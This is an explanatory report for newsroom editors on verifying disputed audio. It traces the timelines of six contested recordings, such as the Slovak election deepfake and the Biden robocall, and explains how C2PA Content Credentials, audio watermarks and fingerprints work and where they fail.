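Free detection tools can do harm where detectors perform poorly. Online detectors wrongly flagged an authentic video of Phyo Min Thein, a former chief minister of Yangon in Myanmar, as fake. A newsroom with no forensic contact to help question that result might have reported it.

Most of the research on this inequality comes from workshops and interviews. For *Deepfakes in the Global South*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues held three workshops with 49 people in Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh, including journalists and fact-checkers. They argue that existing safety rules, designed mainly for richer countries, serve the region badly. For *Implications of deepfake technology for journalistic practice*, Bendahan Bitton, Ötting and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 journalists and media experts, who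 emphasised the need for new verification skills and data literacy. Studies like these can identify obstacles, but they can't show how many more fakes a small newsroom publishes than a large one. Nobody seems to have compared the two using the same recordings.

Cooperation narrows the difference. Journalists from at least three outlets, including the national daily *Estadão* and a regional newspaper, worked on Comprova's check of the Bolsonaro recording, so each could publish the result without doing all the work itself. The check took four days, although one outlet working alone might have taken as long to get the same replies.

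A small newsroom can also prepare before a clip arrives. GIJN recommends keeping a list of experts whom other outlets have quoted on AI audio. A reporter could add direct phone numbers for the officials the paper covers, and record a few minutes of clean speech from each at the next council meeting. Voice comparison now fails for speakers such as a councillor with no speeches online, and the local paper may be the only organisation that ever records them.

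## How long did it take to settle disputed recordings in practice?

Comprova's reporters took four days to reject the anonymous recording in Brazil. The time varied widely across six other cases from 2023 to 2026. Fact-checkers in Slovakia published a verdict in under ten hours, while police in Maryland took 100 days. Two recordings from late 2026 were still in dispute after the people concerned denied them.

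Public evidence from someone independent of the speaker can settle a case, but a denial alone doesn't. In most of these cases, that evidence arrived long after the first headlines.

### Slovakia, September 2023

The Slovak clip appeared two days before the parliamentary election. In it, voices like those of Michal Šimečka, leader of the party Progressive Slovakia, and Monika Tódová, an investigative journalist at the newspaper Denník N, seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The sound was poor, so whoever made the clip had added subtitles and still photographs of the two. Kőváry Sólymos (2023) reconstructed the day in *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax*.

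| Time on 28 September | Event |
|---|---|
| After 10:00 | Somebody creates the video file, according to its metadata |
| 12:05 | Štefan Harabin, a former justice minister, forwards it to his public Telegram channel |
| About 15:00 | Peter Marček, a former MP, posts it on Facebook |
| 15:45 | Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP start work |
| About 16:00 | The police publish a warning about AI-made videos and recordings |
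| Shortly before 22:00 | AFP publishes its finding that the conversation is not authentic |

The check itself took about six of the ten hours. AFP started just 45 minutes after the Facebook post because experts had alerted its fact-checker, Robert Barca. He said that Meta, Facebook's owner, had not alerted him. He knew of no affordable and reliable detector for AI audio, so he consulted specialists in technology, social platforms and hybrid threats. He also listed the passages where the intonation and melody of the speech sounded unnatural. The Italian news agency ANSA (2023) reported that AFP told its readers no tool could identify AI content with absolute certainty.

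Unnatural intonation would be weaker evidence today, and even then it did not convince everyone that the clip was fake. Tódová dismissed the clip as unbelievable until friends told her that their college-educated colleagues had believed it, GIJN reported. She later said that it had sounded like her voice, according to the International Press Institute. AFP had an advantage that an editor with the minister's clip might lack, because both of the named speakers denied the conversation and one was a journalist whose editor-in-chief publicly called the recording a deepfake.

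Facebook labelled the clip false on the day of the verdict, but Marček's copy was still online on 8 November. The clip passed 100,000 views across platforms, in a country with about 3.5 million Facebook users. Meta's rule on manipulated media covered only video at the time, according to *Slovakia*, the Coalition For Women In Journalism's account of the case.

Nobody has established who made the recording. Harabin had forwarded it from a private Telegram account called "Gabika Ha", and it has not been traced further. According to CEDMO's *How AI-generated content influenced parliamentary elections in Slovakia*, the police first declined to investigate, saying the recording was not persuasive enough. A prosecutor ordered an inquiry, which the police halted in October 2024 without interviewing Harabin or asking IT experts to examine the metadata. The prosecutor then ordered another inquiry.

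GIJN wrote that the clip helped swing the election to the pro-Russian candidate Robert Fico. *Beyond the deepfake hype* (De Nadal and Jančárik, 2024) rejects that claim. Exit polls showed Šimečka ahead, but they probably understated Fico's support because many of his distrustful voters avoided pollsters. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half already believed false stories about election manipulation. The clip repeated what many voters already believed, so its effect is very hard to separate from that of years of similar messages.

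### The Biden robocall, January 2024

The cloned Biden call reached New Hampshire voters on Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary. By the end of Monday, NBC News had reported the calls, the Biden campaign had said the president did not record them, the fact-checking site PolitiFact had given the message its lowest rating, and the state attorney general's office had announced an investigation. In its notice, *Voter Suppression Robocall Complaint to Election Law Unit* (2024), the office said the voice appeared to be artificially generated "based on initial indications".

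That finding was provisional, but the context strongly supported it. Biden's name was not on the New Hampshire ballot, and his supporters were asking Democrats to write it in, so a genuine message from him telling them to save their votes for November would have undercut their effort. Engadget's *FCC fines political consultant $6 million for deepfake robocalls* notes that the caller ID showed the number of a former chairwoman of the state Democratic Party, whom reporters could call to check.

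The match from ElevenLabs' own classifier followed within a week. On 6 February, 16 days after the calls, the attorney general announced that investigators had found the source. WBUR (2024), a public radio station, identified the source as Life Corporation, a Texas company, and the carrier as Lingo Telecom. A phone call leaves records with every company that carries it, and officials can demand those records. Investigative reporters cannot, and GIJN describes tracing robocalls as a blind spot for them.

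On 23 February, NBC News identified the clip's maker as Paul Carpenter, a New Orleans magician, who showed its reporters how he had made it. Carpenter said that a political consultant, Steve Kramer, had paid him, and Kramer soon admitted to being behind the calls. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates US telephone services, fined Kramer $6 million in its *Forfeiture Order* (2024). New Hampshire also prosecuted him for voter suppression and for impersonating a candidate, and a jury acquitted him in 2025. By then nobody disputed that the voice was synthetic, and the trial was about whether the call broke state election law.

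### A school principal in Maryland, January to April 2024

The third fake imitated Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School, near Baltimore, who had no press office. On the night of 16 January 2024, a few teachers at the school received an anonymous email with a recording of what sounded like Eiswert making racist and antisemitic remarks about students and local families. The recording spread on social media the next day, and local news outlets soon reported it. The school district put Eiswert on leave while it investigated. He received threats, and police guarded his home. His union said that the recording was an AI fake, but it had no proof.

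Baltimore County police announced an arrest on 25 April after consulting two forensic analysts. One, at the University of Colorado Denver, found traces of AI generation and signs that a person had added background noise afterwards. The other, at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that somebody had spliced several recordings together. Although they described different kinds of tampering, neither accepted the recording as authentic.

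Investigators used account records to link the anonymous email address to Dazhon Darien, the school's athletic director, whose handling of school money Eiswert had been examining. They also found that Darien had used the school's network to look for AI tools. In 2025 he entered an Alford plea to a charge of disrupting a school, meaning he did not admit guilt but accepted that the prosecution could win. The court sentenced him to four months in jail.

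A newsroom could not have forced an email company to hand over its records, but it could have asked Eiswert who might want to harm him. He had told police early on that he suspected Darien. The 100 days also show that a denial can do little to help an innocent person. The union's statement was correct from the beginning, but the union would have said the same if Eiswert had made the remarks.

### Two clips in India, April 2023

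In the southern Indian state of Tamil Nadu, a minister said a recording was fake, but analysts later judged it to be real. In April 2023, political opponents circulated two short clips of a voice like that of Palanivel Thiaga Rajan, then the state's finance minister. In the first, the speaker accused members of his own party of illegally amassing billions of dollars. Thiaga Rajan said within days that the clip was fabricated. He also rejected the second clip, which came out on 25 April.

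On 5 July, 71 days after the second clip's release, the news site Rest of World published a forensic assessment with help from WITNESS's network of analysts. The analysts could not determine whether the first clip was authentic, but they judged that the second was. Thiaga Rajan has maintained that both clips were fakes.

Tamil Nadu's chief minister moved him from the finance ministry to the information technology ministry on 11 May, eight weeks before the assessment. The government did not give the clips as the reason, so the timing is only weak evidence that they led to the move. The case does show that whether a recording has political consequences can be decided well before anyone examines the audio.

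The case also shows why clips from one source need separate verdicts. An editor who had covered both in one story, "minister says leaked recordings are fake", could not have reported that one was probably genuine and the other unresolved.

### The liar's dividend

As people learn that convincing fakes exist, they become more willing to believe someone who calls a genuine recording fake. The lawyers Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron named this effect the liar's dividend. The liar doesn't have to prove anything, and may gain enough if voters stay unsure until they lose interest. Michael Colborne, a researcher at the investigative group Bellingcat, told Kőváry Sólymos that people already dismiss material as AI-generated without proof.

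The best evidence on whether such denials work comes from *The Liar's Dividend*, a 2024 paper by the political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno. They ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real scandal involving a politician. Some then saw an invented response in which the politician claimed the story was misinformation, and the researchers compared how much support the politician kept.

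Researchers tested two versions of the politician's false claim. One created uncertainty by suggesting that people could no longer tell what was true. The other urged supporters to rally against opponents who were spreading lies. Both increased support for the politician, among opponents as well as supporters, and worked better than apologising or saying nothing.

These gains came from written reports of a scandal. The same claims were largely ineffective when participants saw the politician on video. The experiments did not test audio alone, which is what an editor has with the minister's clip. A voice is more direct evidence than a written account, but it lacks the face and setting that make a video hard to deny. My guess is that the effect of denying a recording may lie between the two. Voice clones have also become far more common since the researchers collected their data, which probably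 makes a denial more believable. For instance, listeners in Müller and Choong's game accepted a smaller share of genuine clips than players had in 2021.

The study found no fall in general trust in the media after these claims. But it tested only a single invented denial in a survey, so it can't show what happens when voters hear such denials every week, or whether a forensic finding ten weeks later removes the benefit.

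De Nadal and Jančárik point to the reverse problem, in which politicians present a fake as genuine and claim to believe it. Harabin and Marček both spread the Slovak clip. When reporters asked, Harabin said he didn't remember sharing it, and Marček said he receives hundreds of messages and posts what he likes. These answers carried little risk for them, because it is hard to prove that somebody knew a recording was fake.

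### A phone call about a Senate candidate, October 2026

On 11 October 2026, the activist Nick Sortor posted a 47-second recording of a phone call on X as proof that James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for US Senate in Texas, had been a patient at a mental health centre in Ohio. Talarico had been out of public view from 30 September to 9 October, and his campaign had said he had the flu. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim That A Recording Proves Texas Senate* (2026) prints a transcript, in which a man asks about Talarico and a woman replies that he "was just discharged this evening".

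The Lindner Center of Hope, the clinic in question, replied on X the same day, about six hours and 40 minutes after Sortor's post. It said it had never treated Talarico. About an hour and a half later, Talarico posted that he had never been to Ohio. These times come from the posts' identification numbers, in which X records the time of posting. People were still asking on 15 October whether the voices were synthetic, as the title of Saul (2026), *Was the Talarico Audio AI?*, shows.

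Even knowing for certain whether the audio was AI-generated wouldn't settle the claim about Talarico. His voice isn't on the recording, so a forger didn't need to clone anyone's. An actor could have played the receptionist, or a real employee could have misread a screen or confused two names.

The clinic's statement is much stronger than an ordinary denial because the clinic holds the admission records. If Talarico had been a patient, the clinic would normally have refused to comment under US privacy rules. In the transcript, the woman says "this evening", so the date of the call matters, and Sortor's post did not give one. If the call took place on 9 October, her answer would conflict with Talarico's appearance that day at a music festival in Austin.

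### The Karen Bass clip, December 2026

The newest case is also the most similar to the minister's clip. On Thursday 3 December 2026, VeniceIntel, an X account that covers crime in Los Angeles, posted a 23-second clip in which a voice like that of the city's mayor, Karen Bass, disparaged immigrant workers. John Alle, the founder of a local campaign group, shared it and said that multiple AI sources had verified it, according to *Bass Blasts 'AI-Generated' Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026), from the local site MyNewsLA. The article doesn't name those sources. If they were general chatbots, their agreement is very weak evidence, since such models have done about as well as guessing in tests.

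At 9:40 on Friday morning, the conservative site RedState published *Karen Bass Silent As Alleged Audio on Replacing Gardeners* (Weiss, 2026). Mayor Bass then released a statement calling the clip fake and AI-generated. Newsroom America carried it at 2:56 that afternoon, Los Angeles time, in *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026). RedState gives no time zone, so the gap between the two stories was a little over five hours if the site uses Pacific time, or a little over eight if it uses Eastern.

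A few hours without a reply from an office are poor evidence that a recording is real. The office may need that long to find the clip, ask the mayor and agree on a statement, whether or not she said the words. The Lindner Center took nearly seven hours to answer a claim it could check in its own files.

No independent analysis appears to have come out by 5 December, so the clip remains disputed. Bass said AI had made it but offered no evidence. MyNewsLA called the audio fake in its opening sentence without attributing the claim to her. Newsroom America attributed it to her in its headline, which is all the evidence supports.

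Reporters can test almost nothing in the recording. It begins in the middle of a thought about university campuses and doesn't indicate when or where the conversation took place, or who else was there. The most useful evidence would be the rest of the conversation or an account from whoever recorded it, and VeniceIntel is the obvious place to ask for either.

That October, the campaign of Nithya Raman, who was running against Bass for mayor of Los Angeles, had already filed ethics complaints about an AI voice that impersonated Raman. Seedorff (2026), in *Fake AI voice posing as Nithya Raman draws ethics complaints*, reports that the complaints were against a super PAC, a political group that can spend without limit but must stay independent of candidates. The episode makes it more plausible that somebody would fake Bass's voice, but it would also make a false denial easier to believe.

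### Comparing the six cases

The table gives the hours from when each clip became public. Most of the early figures are upper limits, because the exact hour of a post or the first article is often unknown.

| Recording | Hours to first report | Hours to a reliable verdict | Decisive evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak election clip | Under 10 | Under 10 | Experts' listening, with denials from both supposed speakers |
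| Biden robocall | Under 48 | Under 48 (provisional); about 800 for the maker's account | Context at first, then phone records and a confession |
| Pikesville principal | Under 48 | About 2,400 | Email account records and forensic analysis |
| Thiaga Rajan, second clip | Under 48 | About 1,700 | Forensic analysis |
| Talarico phone call | Under 14 | None on the voices by 15 October | The clinic's statement, which answers only the claim about treatment |
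| Karen Bass clip | Under 34 | None by 5 December | None yet |

An editor could not have reached a reliable verdict within an hour in any of these cases. The fastest verdict took AFP six hours of work, for a poor recording of a conversation that both people denied. In some cases, though, an editor could have found a reason to wait. In New Hampshire, the absurdity of the message and phoning the woman whose number the call displayed would have been enough to keep a newsroom from reporting that Biden had told people not to vote.

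No detector settled a case alone. The ElevenLabs classifier came closest, but it confirmed what officials and fact-checkers had already said. In Pikesville and Tamil Nadu, human analysts interpreted the technical evidence, which took longer than a newsroom near a deadline can wait. Detectors have improved a great deal since 2024, so a current one might have flagged the Biden clone in seconds. It would have helped much less with a receptionist played by an actor, or with a minister who insisted that a real recording was fake.

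Tracing was the most conclusive evidence, but usually only the authorities could get it. They obtained the phone carriers' records and the details of the Pikesville email account. Reporters can sometimes trace a clip through public material instead. In January 2026 a "leaked" recording of Donald Trump spread on Facebook. In the PolitiFact article *This isn't leaked audio of Donald Trump talking about Epstein and Venezuela*, Briceño found that the first part came from OpenAI's video generator, Sora. Finding the original of the second part settled that it was a genuine clip from November 2025, with a false description of what Trump was talking about.

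Finding the person responsible for a fake clip takes longer than showing that it is fake. AFP rejected the Slovak conversation in an afternoon and an evening, but more than a year later the police still had no suspect. In New Hampshire the two steps were about a month apart. A newsroom deciding whether to publish needs only an early finding on authenticity, and can report on the search for the forger later.

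### Why famous cases are a poor sample

These recordings are well known because they involved an election, a prosecution or a long public argument, so they can't show how long a typical dispute lasts. The Slovak campaign also produced fakes that few people outside the country remember. On 27 September, the day before the famous clip appeared, the fact-checking group Demagog.sk debunked one in which a voice like Šimečka's promised to raise beer prices. Another had falsely shown President Zuzana Čaputová endorsing a far-right candidate, according to the AI Incident Database's *Deepfake Recordings Allegedly Influence Slovakian Election*. Counting only the famous clip leaves out the fakes that fact-checkers debunked quickly.

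The bias can also run the other way. If a newsroom receives a genuine recording, hears a firm denial and drops the story, the public never learns that there was a dispute. Cases like this, in which a false denial succeeds, leave no verdict or date to record. Pikesville, by contrast, was investigated unusually closely, with police using subpoenas and spending three months on a recording from a single school.

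The ratio of real to fake clips in the table isn't meaningful either. The table includes the Thiaga Rajan recordings because a politician dismissed them as AI, and the two 2026 cases because they were recent and contested. An editor can use these timelines to judge what kind of evidence might turn up and roughly how late, but not to estimate the chance that the next leaked call is fake.

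## How do Content Credentials and watermarks work on audio?

In most of the disputed cases, reporters or police had to work out where a clip came from after it had spread. Content Credentials and watermarks record something about a clip's origin when software makes or edits it. Content Credentials are attached to the file, while a watermark is a signal hidden in the sound, so it can remain in a copy that has lost its credentials.

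### Signing a radio interview

Suppose a radio reporter interviews the minister for 20 minutes with a recorder that supports Content Credentials. When the reporter presses stop, the device saves a WAV file and builds a manifest, the signed package that holds the file's credentials. In C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the specification for the format, each statement in a manifest is an "assertion". One required assertion lists actions. Here it records only that the device created the file, and from what kind of source. Other assertions can give the device, time and place.

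A second compulsory assertion ties the manifest to the sound. It contains a hash, a short number calculated from the file's contents. C2PA advises developers to use SHA-256, a standard method whose hashes are always 32 bytes long. Twenty minutes of speech at 48,000 measurements a second fills about 115 million bytes, and changing any one of them changes the hash. The calculation skips the space set aside for the manifest.

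The recorder then gathers references to all the assertions into a single record, the claim, and signs it. A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a private key can produce for a given piece of data, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. The recorder writes the finished manifest at the end of the WAV file.

A recorder with an internet connection can also request confirmation from a time-stamp authority that the file and its manifest existed at that moment. A manifest without a time-stamp becomes invalid when its signing certificate expires, according to a C2PA white paper (2025). Another program can add the time-stamp later, while the certificate is still valid.

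Back at the station, a producer cuts the interview to eight minutes in an editing program that supports the standard. The program checks the recorder's manifest, then adds its own, which lists the edits, identifies the 20-minute file as the "parent" and contains the hash of the eight-minute version. The recorder's manifest stays in the file as part of its history.

Both signatures so far belong to tools. C2PA's current rules allow only hardware and software to sign manifests, according to IPTC (2026), which sets technical standards for the news media. The station adds its name in a separate statement signed with a second certificate, which can be checked against IPTC's list of verified news publishers. Listeners need the station's signature to know whether it stands behind the interview, because the manifest's signature may show only the name of a software company.

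### Checking the file

A listener can open the interview in a validator, a program that reads credentials. The validator recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. It checks the signature with the public key in the signer's certificate. It then checks whether C2PA's trust list includes the authority that issued the certificate, much as a web browser checks a site's certificate against its own list before showing the site as secure. It also checks any time-stamp and looks for signs that the issuer has revoked the certificate.

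The trust list matters because anyone can create a certificate, call it "National Radio" and sign a fake with it. The hash and signature checks would both pass, and only the missing entry on the list would show that no recognised authority had vouched for the signer.

Suppose somebody downloads the interview and cuts out the second in which the minister says "not". If they use an ordinary program that leaves the manifest in place, the hash no longer matches. The validator reports that the file has changed since signing, but not what the missing second contained.

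Converting the file from WAV to MP3 can cause the same failure even though the words are unchanged, because the hash covers the stored bytes, not the sound. Many converters drop the manifest. A converter that supports the standard would sign a new manifest that records the conversion.

| What happens to the signed interview | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Valid |
| An ordinary program cuts one second and keeps the manifest | Invalid, because the hash doesn't match |
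| A program that supports C2PA cuts one second | Valid, with a new signature and the edit in the history |
| An ordinary converter turns the WAV file into an MP3 | Invalid if the converter copies the manifest across, otherwise no credentials |
| Somebody changes the date in the manifest | Invalid, because the signed data have changed |
| Somebody deletes the manifest, or plays the interview aloud and records it again | No credentials |

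Deleting a manifest takes no skill. IPTC describes credentials as removable by design, because many programs have legitimate reasons to strip extra data from files. Re-recording a clip also removes them, and AI Frontiers notes that nothing can prevent this. In either case, nobody can distinguish the resulting file from one that was never signed.

A forger who cut the "not" would therefore delete the manifest too, so the check would catch only someone careless enough to leave it in. The station can still show everyone the version it published and use the signature to prove that nobody has altered it since.

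### What a valid credential proves

A valid credential proves that the holder of a particular certificate signed the file and that the file hasn't changed since. A trusted time-stamp also proves that the file existed by a certain time. The credential is still valid if the minister lies in the interview. C2PA states that credentials don't indicate whether the provenance information is true. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft report by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), adds that trust in the content depends on how much people trust the signer.

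A recorder's signature also doesn't prove that a person was speaking. If a forger plays a voice clone through a loudspeaker, a signing recorder will correctly certify the result as a microphone recording. Sony's cameras partly address this problem for pictures because they can store depth information that shows whether the subject was a flat screen, but that would not help with a loudspeaker in an ordinary room.

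The recorder's security also matters. Young and colleagues conclude that a conventional offline device can't give high-confidence results, because the person holding it may be able to reach its private key or feed it false data. They recommend secure enclaves, protected areas of hardware that isolate the signing process from the rest of the device. C2PA has defined security levels for signing products, and the issuer records the level in the certificate, so a validator could show listeners how well protected the recorder was.

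Most genuine recordings have no credentials, so their absence doesn't show that a file is fake. Whoever leaked the minister's clip would have good reason to delete the credentials, because a manifest can hold the time and place of recording and details of the device. IPTC recommends that newsrooms protect sources by removing all earlier credentials before publication and signing the file afresh. The audience must then trust the newsroom's account of everything that happened to the file before that signature.

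Content Credentials are most informative when they are evidence against a clip's authenticity. If a supposed leak still has a valid manifest from a voice generator stating that AI created the file, that is very strong evidence that the file came out of that system. The editor should still ask what the input was, because somebody could have run a genuine recording through an AI tool that signs its output.

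### What the standard supports for sound

The May 2025 version of the specification explains how to embed a manifest in WAV, its broadcast variant BWF, MP3, FLAC, AAC, ALAC and M4A files. C2PA added Ogg Vorbis in version 2.3. Software may not support a format until after the standard does. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Supported file formats*, a list for its free developers' toolkit, includes FLAC, M4A, MP3 and WAV but not Ogg. Neither that list nor the May 2025 specification includes WhatsApp's Opus format. When a format can't hold a manifest, a signer can store it separately from the audio, but a source who forwards a voice message is unlikely to do so.

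A live programme has no finished file to hash, so the standard divides the stream into segments of a few seconds and permits two ways of signing them. In the first, every segment has its own full manifest. In the second, the stream opens with a manifest and a set of keys, and each later segment has only a short signed message. The Streaming Video Technology Alliance's software library, *@svta/cml-c2pa*, supports both. Haller describes a demonstration of the second method in which the player checks each segment as it arrives, so altered or reordered segments fail the check. IPTC reported in July 2026 that nobody was yet using live signing in production. Both methods are for digital streams, so they can't be used for FM radio or ordinary phone calls.

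C2PA launched a conformance programme on 4 June 2025 to check that products follow the specification and meet its security requirements. A company signs a legal agreement and submits evidence, and C2PA publishes a list of the products that pass. By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, according to C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026). The list now includes a validator from the music company SoundPatrol, according to a company press release on 01net.

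Content Credentials are still less widely supported for sound than for pictures. IPTC's list of available products includes cameras from Canon, Leica, Nikon and Sony, Google's Pixel phones and Adobe's video editor Premiere, but no dedicated sound recorder, so the signing recorder in the example is mostly hypothetical. A radio station would probably add its first signature with editing or publishing software, and the manifest could not show what happened to the recording before then.

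Several voice companies sign synthetic speech. ElevenLabs says it uses C2PA credentials. Resemble AI's *C2PA content credentials in watermark detection* (2026) announced that the company had become an approved C2PA issuer in May 2026. A month after the approval, Resemble AI added signing to its watermarking tool. Deepdub, which dubs films and programmes, signs its finished WAV and MP4 files automatically. If signing fails, it delivers the file unsigned, and speech that customers stream from its generator has no manifest. OpenAI lists credentials for its images but only a watermark for its audio. A clip may therefore arrive without credentials even if it comes from a company that supports the standard.

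### How a watermark hides in sound

*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-generated Audio Content* (Serra, Araz and colleagues, 2026), a study for the European Commission, describes older watermarks based on signal processing, such as spread spectrum, and newer ones based on neural networks.

In a simple version of watermarking, software uses a secret key to generate a long random sequence of +1s and −1s. It scales the sequence down until listeners can't hear it and adds it to the audio, one value for each measurement. A detector with the same key multiplies each measurement by the matching +1 or −1 and averages the products. In unmarked speech, the positive and negative products nearly cancel out. In marked speech, the watermark adds the same small positive amount to every product, because +1 times +1 and −1 times −1 both equal 1.

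The average score of a marked clip, counted in standard deviations of the score for unmarked speech, is

score = r × √n

where r is the strength of the mark relative to the speech and n is the number of measurements. Take a mark 1% as strong as the speech, at 16,000 measurements a second. Four seconds gives 64,000 measurements and an average score of 2.5. With a threshold that allows 1% false alarms, the detector would find the mark in about 58% of four-second clips, 89% of eight-second clips and practically all 30-second clips.

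Longer recordings help here much more than they help ordinary detectors, because the random sequence gives new evidence at every measurement.

The calculation assumes that nobody has changed the file. Trimming or speeding up a clip moves the sequence out of step, so the detector has to search for the right alignment. Compression can strip out a faint mark. A stronger mark survives more processing but may become audible, and Serra and colleagues note that putting more information in the mark makes it harder to keep it both durable and inaudible.

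In newer systems, developers generally train one neural network to add the mark and another to find it. During training they compress, filter or add noise to the marked speech so that the networks learn to use a signal that survives these changes. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) describes Meta's AudioSeal, in which one network produces a signal that the software adds to the waveform, and a detector reports whether the mark is present and in which parts of the recording. The detector can also read an optional 16-bit message. Locating the mark could help with partly edited clips, for example by showing that three seconds of a genuine two-minute call came from a generator.

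### Who marks their audio

Google's SynthID is becoming the most widely used watermark for commercial voices. *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as a family of systems for images, video, audio and text, each with a matching detector. ElevenLabs adopted it in June 2026, according to *As AI voices get harder to spot, ElevenLabs adopts Google’s SynthID* (Sood, 2026). It began with speech made by free users and planned to extend the watermark to all its audio within weeks. OpenAI also puts SynthID in supported audio.

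Resemble AI has its own watermark, and its detector has recognised SynthID as well since June, according to Resemble AI's *C2PA signing and SynthID detection* (2026). Microsoft, Adobe and Sony have each developed their own watermarks, but a detector for one watermark generally can't read another.

An editor can now check for some of these marks without an account at a specialist company. ElevenLabs has a free page for detecting its own marks. On 7 October 2026, Google announced a public detector for material made with its AI or its partners' tools (Kohli, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*, 2026). It accepts audio as well as images and video (GadgetBond, *Google opens SynthID Detector to everyone*, 2026). As with the older ElevenLabs classifier, a negative result rules out very little.

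### How well the marks survive

Fletcher, in *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID*, reports that the watermark survives trimming, speed changes and file conversion, with a high detection rate and few false alarms, but he gives no figures. Researchers have published figures for other systems, mostly ones that anyone can download.

*Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (September 2026) compares AudioSeal, Microsoft's WavMark and a new system called DeltaMark. The table gives the share of marked clips each detector found, followed by its false alarm rate.

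| Processing | AudioSeal | WavMark | DeltaMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 at 32 kbit/s | 100% / 0% | 96.7% / 0% | 100% / 0.6% |
| AAC at 64 kbit/s | 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 100% / 1.0% |
| DAC neural codec, highest of three quality settings | 91.0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 99.5% / 0.4% |
| DAC neural codec, lowest setting | 55.2% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 96.5% / 0.3% |
| TiCodec neural codec | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 6.9% / 0.2% |

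The best watermarks survive MP3 compression even at 32 kbit/s, which is heavy, so ordinary file conversion is no longer much of a threat to them. Neural codecs are far more damaging because they rebuild the speech and often lose the watermark in the process. AI tools that clean up speech by rebuilding the voice may well erase a watermark too, even when the user isn't trying to deceive anyone.

*Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (November 2026) reports detection rates at a threshold that allows 1% false alarms. Its models coped best with unfamiliar codecs when trained on both Mimi and SNAC, but even then they didn't exceed 90% detection on either of those two. WavMark failed on every neural codec except DAC, on which it had scored zero in the September test. The two studies may have used different versions of DAC or different thresholds, so a detection rate depends on the test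 set-up as well as the watermark.

Room echo remained difficult for the November models, though they were moderately robust to added noise and filtering. These results are the closest evidence on what happens when a forger plays a marked clip through a loudspeaker and records it on a phone. Measured rates for that sequence are hard to find, and ElevenLabs doesn't list re-recording among the changes its mark survives. Re-recording also removes Content Credentials and defeats some detectors, so an editor shouldn't expect much from any of these tools on a clip that sounds as if it came from a loudspeaker.

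Watermark detectors can also raise false alarms. *Tokens Change, Structure Endures* (2026) tested several of them on unmarked speech from three AI voice models, after passing it through neural codecs up to eight times. AudioSeal wrongly found a mark in 10.5% of the clips from one model after eight passes through Mimi, and in 45.9% to 75.3% of the clips from all three after eight passes through EnCodec. The other detectors flagged at most 2.5%. On 1,000 recordings of human speech, they flagged at most 1.6%, but AudioSeal's threshold was again unsuitable. Few real clips go through a neural codec eight times, but the results show that a 100% detection rate after such processing can be meaningless if the detector also flags unmarked speech.

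### What a watermark proves

A reliable watermark is strong evidence that all or part of the sound passed through a particular company's system. It doesn't show that anyone meant to deceive, since an openly dubbed interview would have the same mark.

Suppose again that 20% of clips like the minister's are fake, and that 30% of the fakes come from generators that add a watermark. Suppose also that the detector finds 95% of the marks and wrongly reports one in 1% of unmarked clips. A clip is then 88% likely to be fake if the detector reports a mark, and still 15% likely if it doesn't. If the false alarm rate rose to 10.5%, a clip with a reported mark would be only 46% likely to be fake.

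People can also remove or forge watermarks. Serra and colleagues cite an old motto of the field, "Keep Honest People Honest", and note that watermarks generally don't offer the security of cryptography. IPTC explains that companies keep their methods secret because others could reverse-engineer a published one. Public detectors carry a related risk, since attackers can learn from their results. In January 2026, Young and colleagues advised companies to add safeguards, such as several marks or unique keys, before making their detectors public.

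A forged mark could do more harm than a missing one. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal" attack for making authentic material look synthetic, or synthetic material look authentic. If the minister's clip is genuine, a copy with a forged AI watermark would support a false denial, so an editor who finds a mark in one copy should also look for it in the earliest copy. ElevenLabs says nobody can transfer its mark to audio it did not generate, though Fletcher doesn't describe a test of this.

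### Restoring a lost manifest

A watermark can help recover credentials that a platform has stripped. The station's software would hide an identifier in the interview's sound, then sign the file and store a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If somebody later finds the interview on social media without its credentials, a validator can read the identifier and use it to fetch the stored manifest. C2PA calls credentials that people can recover this way "durable".

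The identifier has to be long enough to give each file a unique value. A 16-bit message like AudioSeal's can distinguish only 65,536 recordings, which a large broadcaster could use up. The validator also needs to know which watermark to look for. According to IPTC, it currently has to query every system on C2PA's list of approved methods. ElevenLabs hopes SynthID will be added to that list so that validators can recover its clips' lost credentials.

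A fingerprint does the same job without adding anything to the sound. Software calculates it from features of the recording, such as the pattern of its strongest frequencies over time, and looks for a close match in a database. This works even for old recordings that nobody marked. But close matches can be wrong, so C2PA recommends that a person review the results. Young and colleagues consider fingerprints useful in manual investigations, but too uncertain for high-confidence checks and expensive to run at scale.

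Fingerprints can also expose a transplanted watermark. If somebody copied the station's watermark onto a different recording, the lookup would return the station's genuine manifest and make the fake look official. But if the station included a fingerprint of the interview in that manifest, the validator can compare it with the clip's fingerprint and report a mismatch.

A restored manifest is weaker evidence than one that stayed in the file. The platform has changed the bytes, so the hash can't match, and the validator can show only the history of an interview that closely resembles the clip. Watermarks and fingerprints are meant to tolerate small changes, so both might still match after somebody cuts the word "not". To find the cut, the listener would have to compare the clip with the station's original recording, which the repository doesn't have to store.

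Recovering the original manifest works better against a false date. Somebody could strip the credentials from a three-year-old interview with the minister, sign it with a new certificate and present it as this week's. The new manifest may pass every check, but a search by watermark or fingerprint could return the station's original manifest, time-stamped three years earlier.

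## Do credentials and watermarks shift the advantage from forgers to verifiers?

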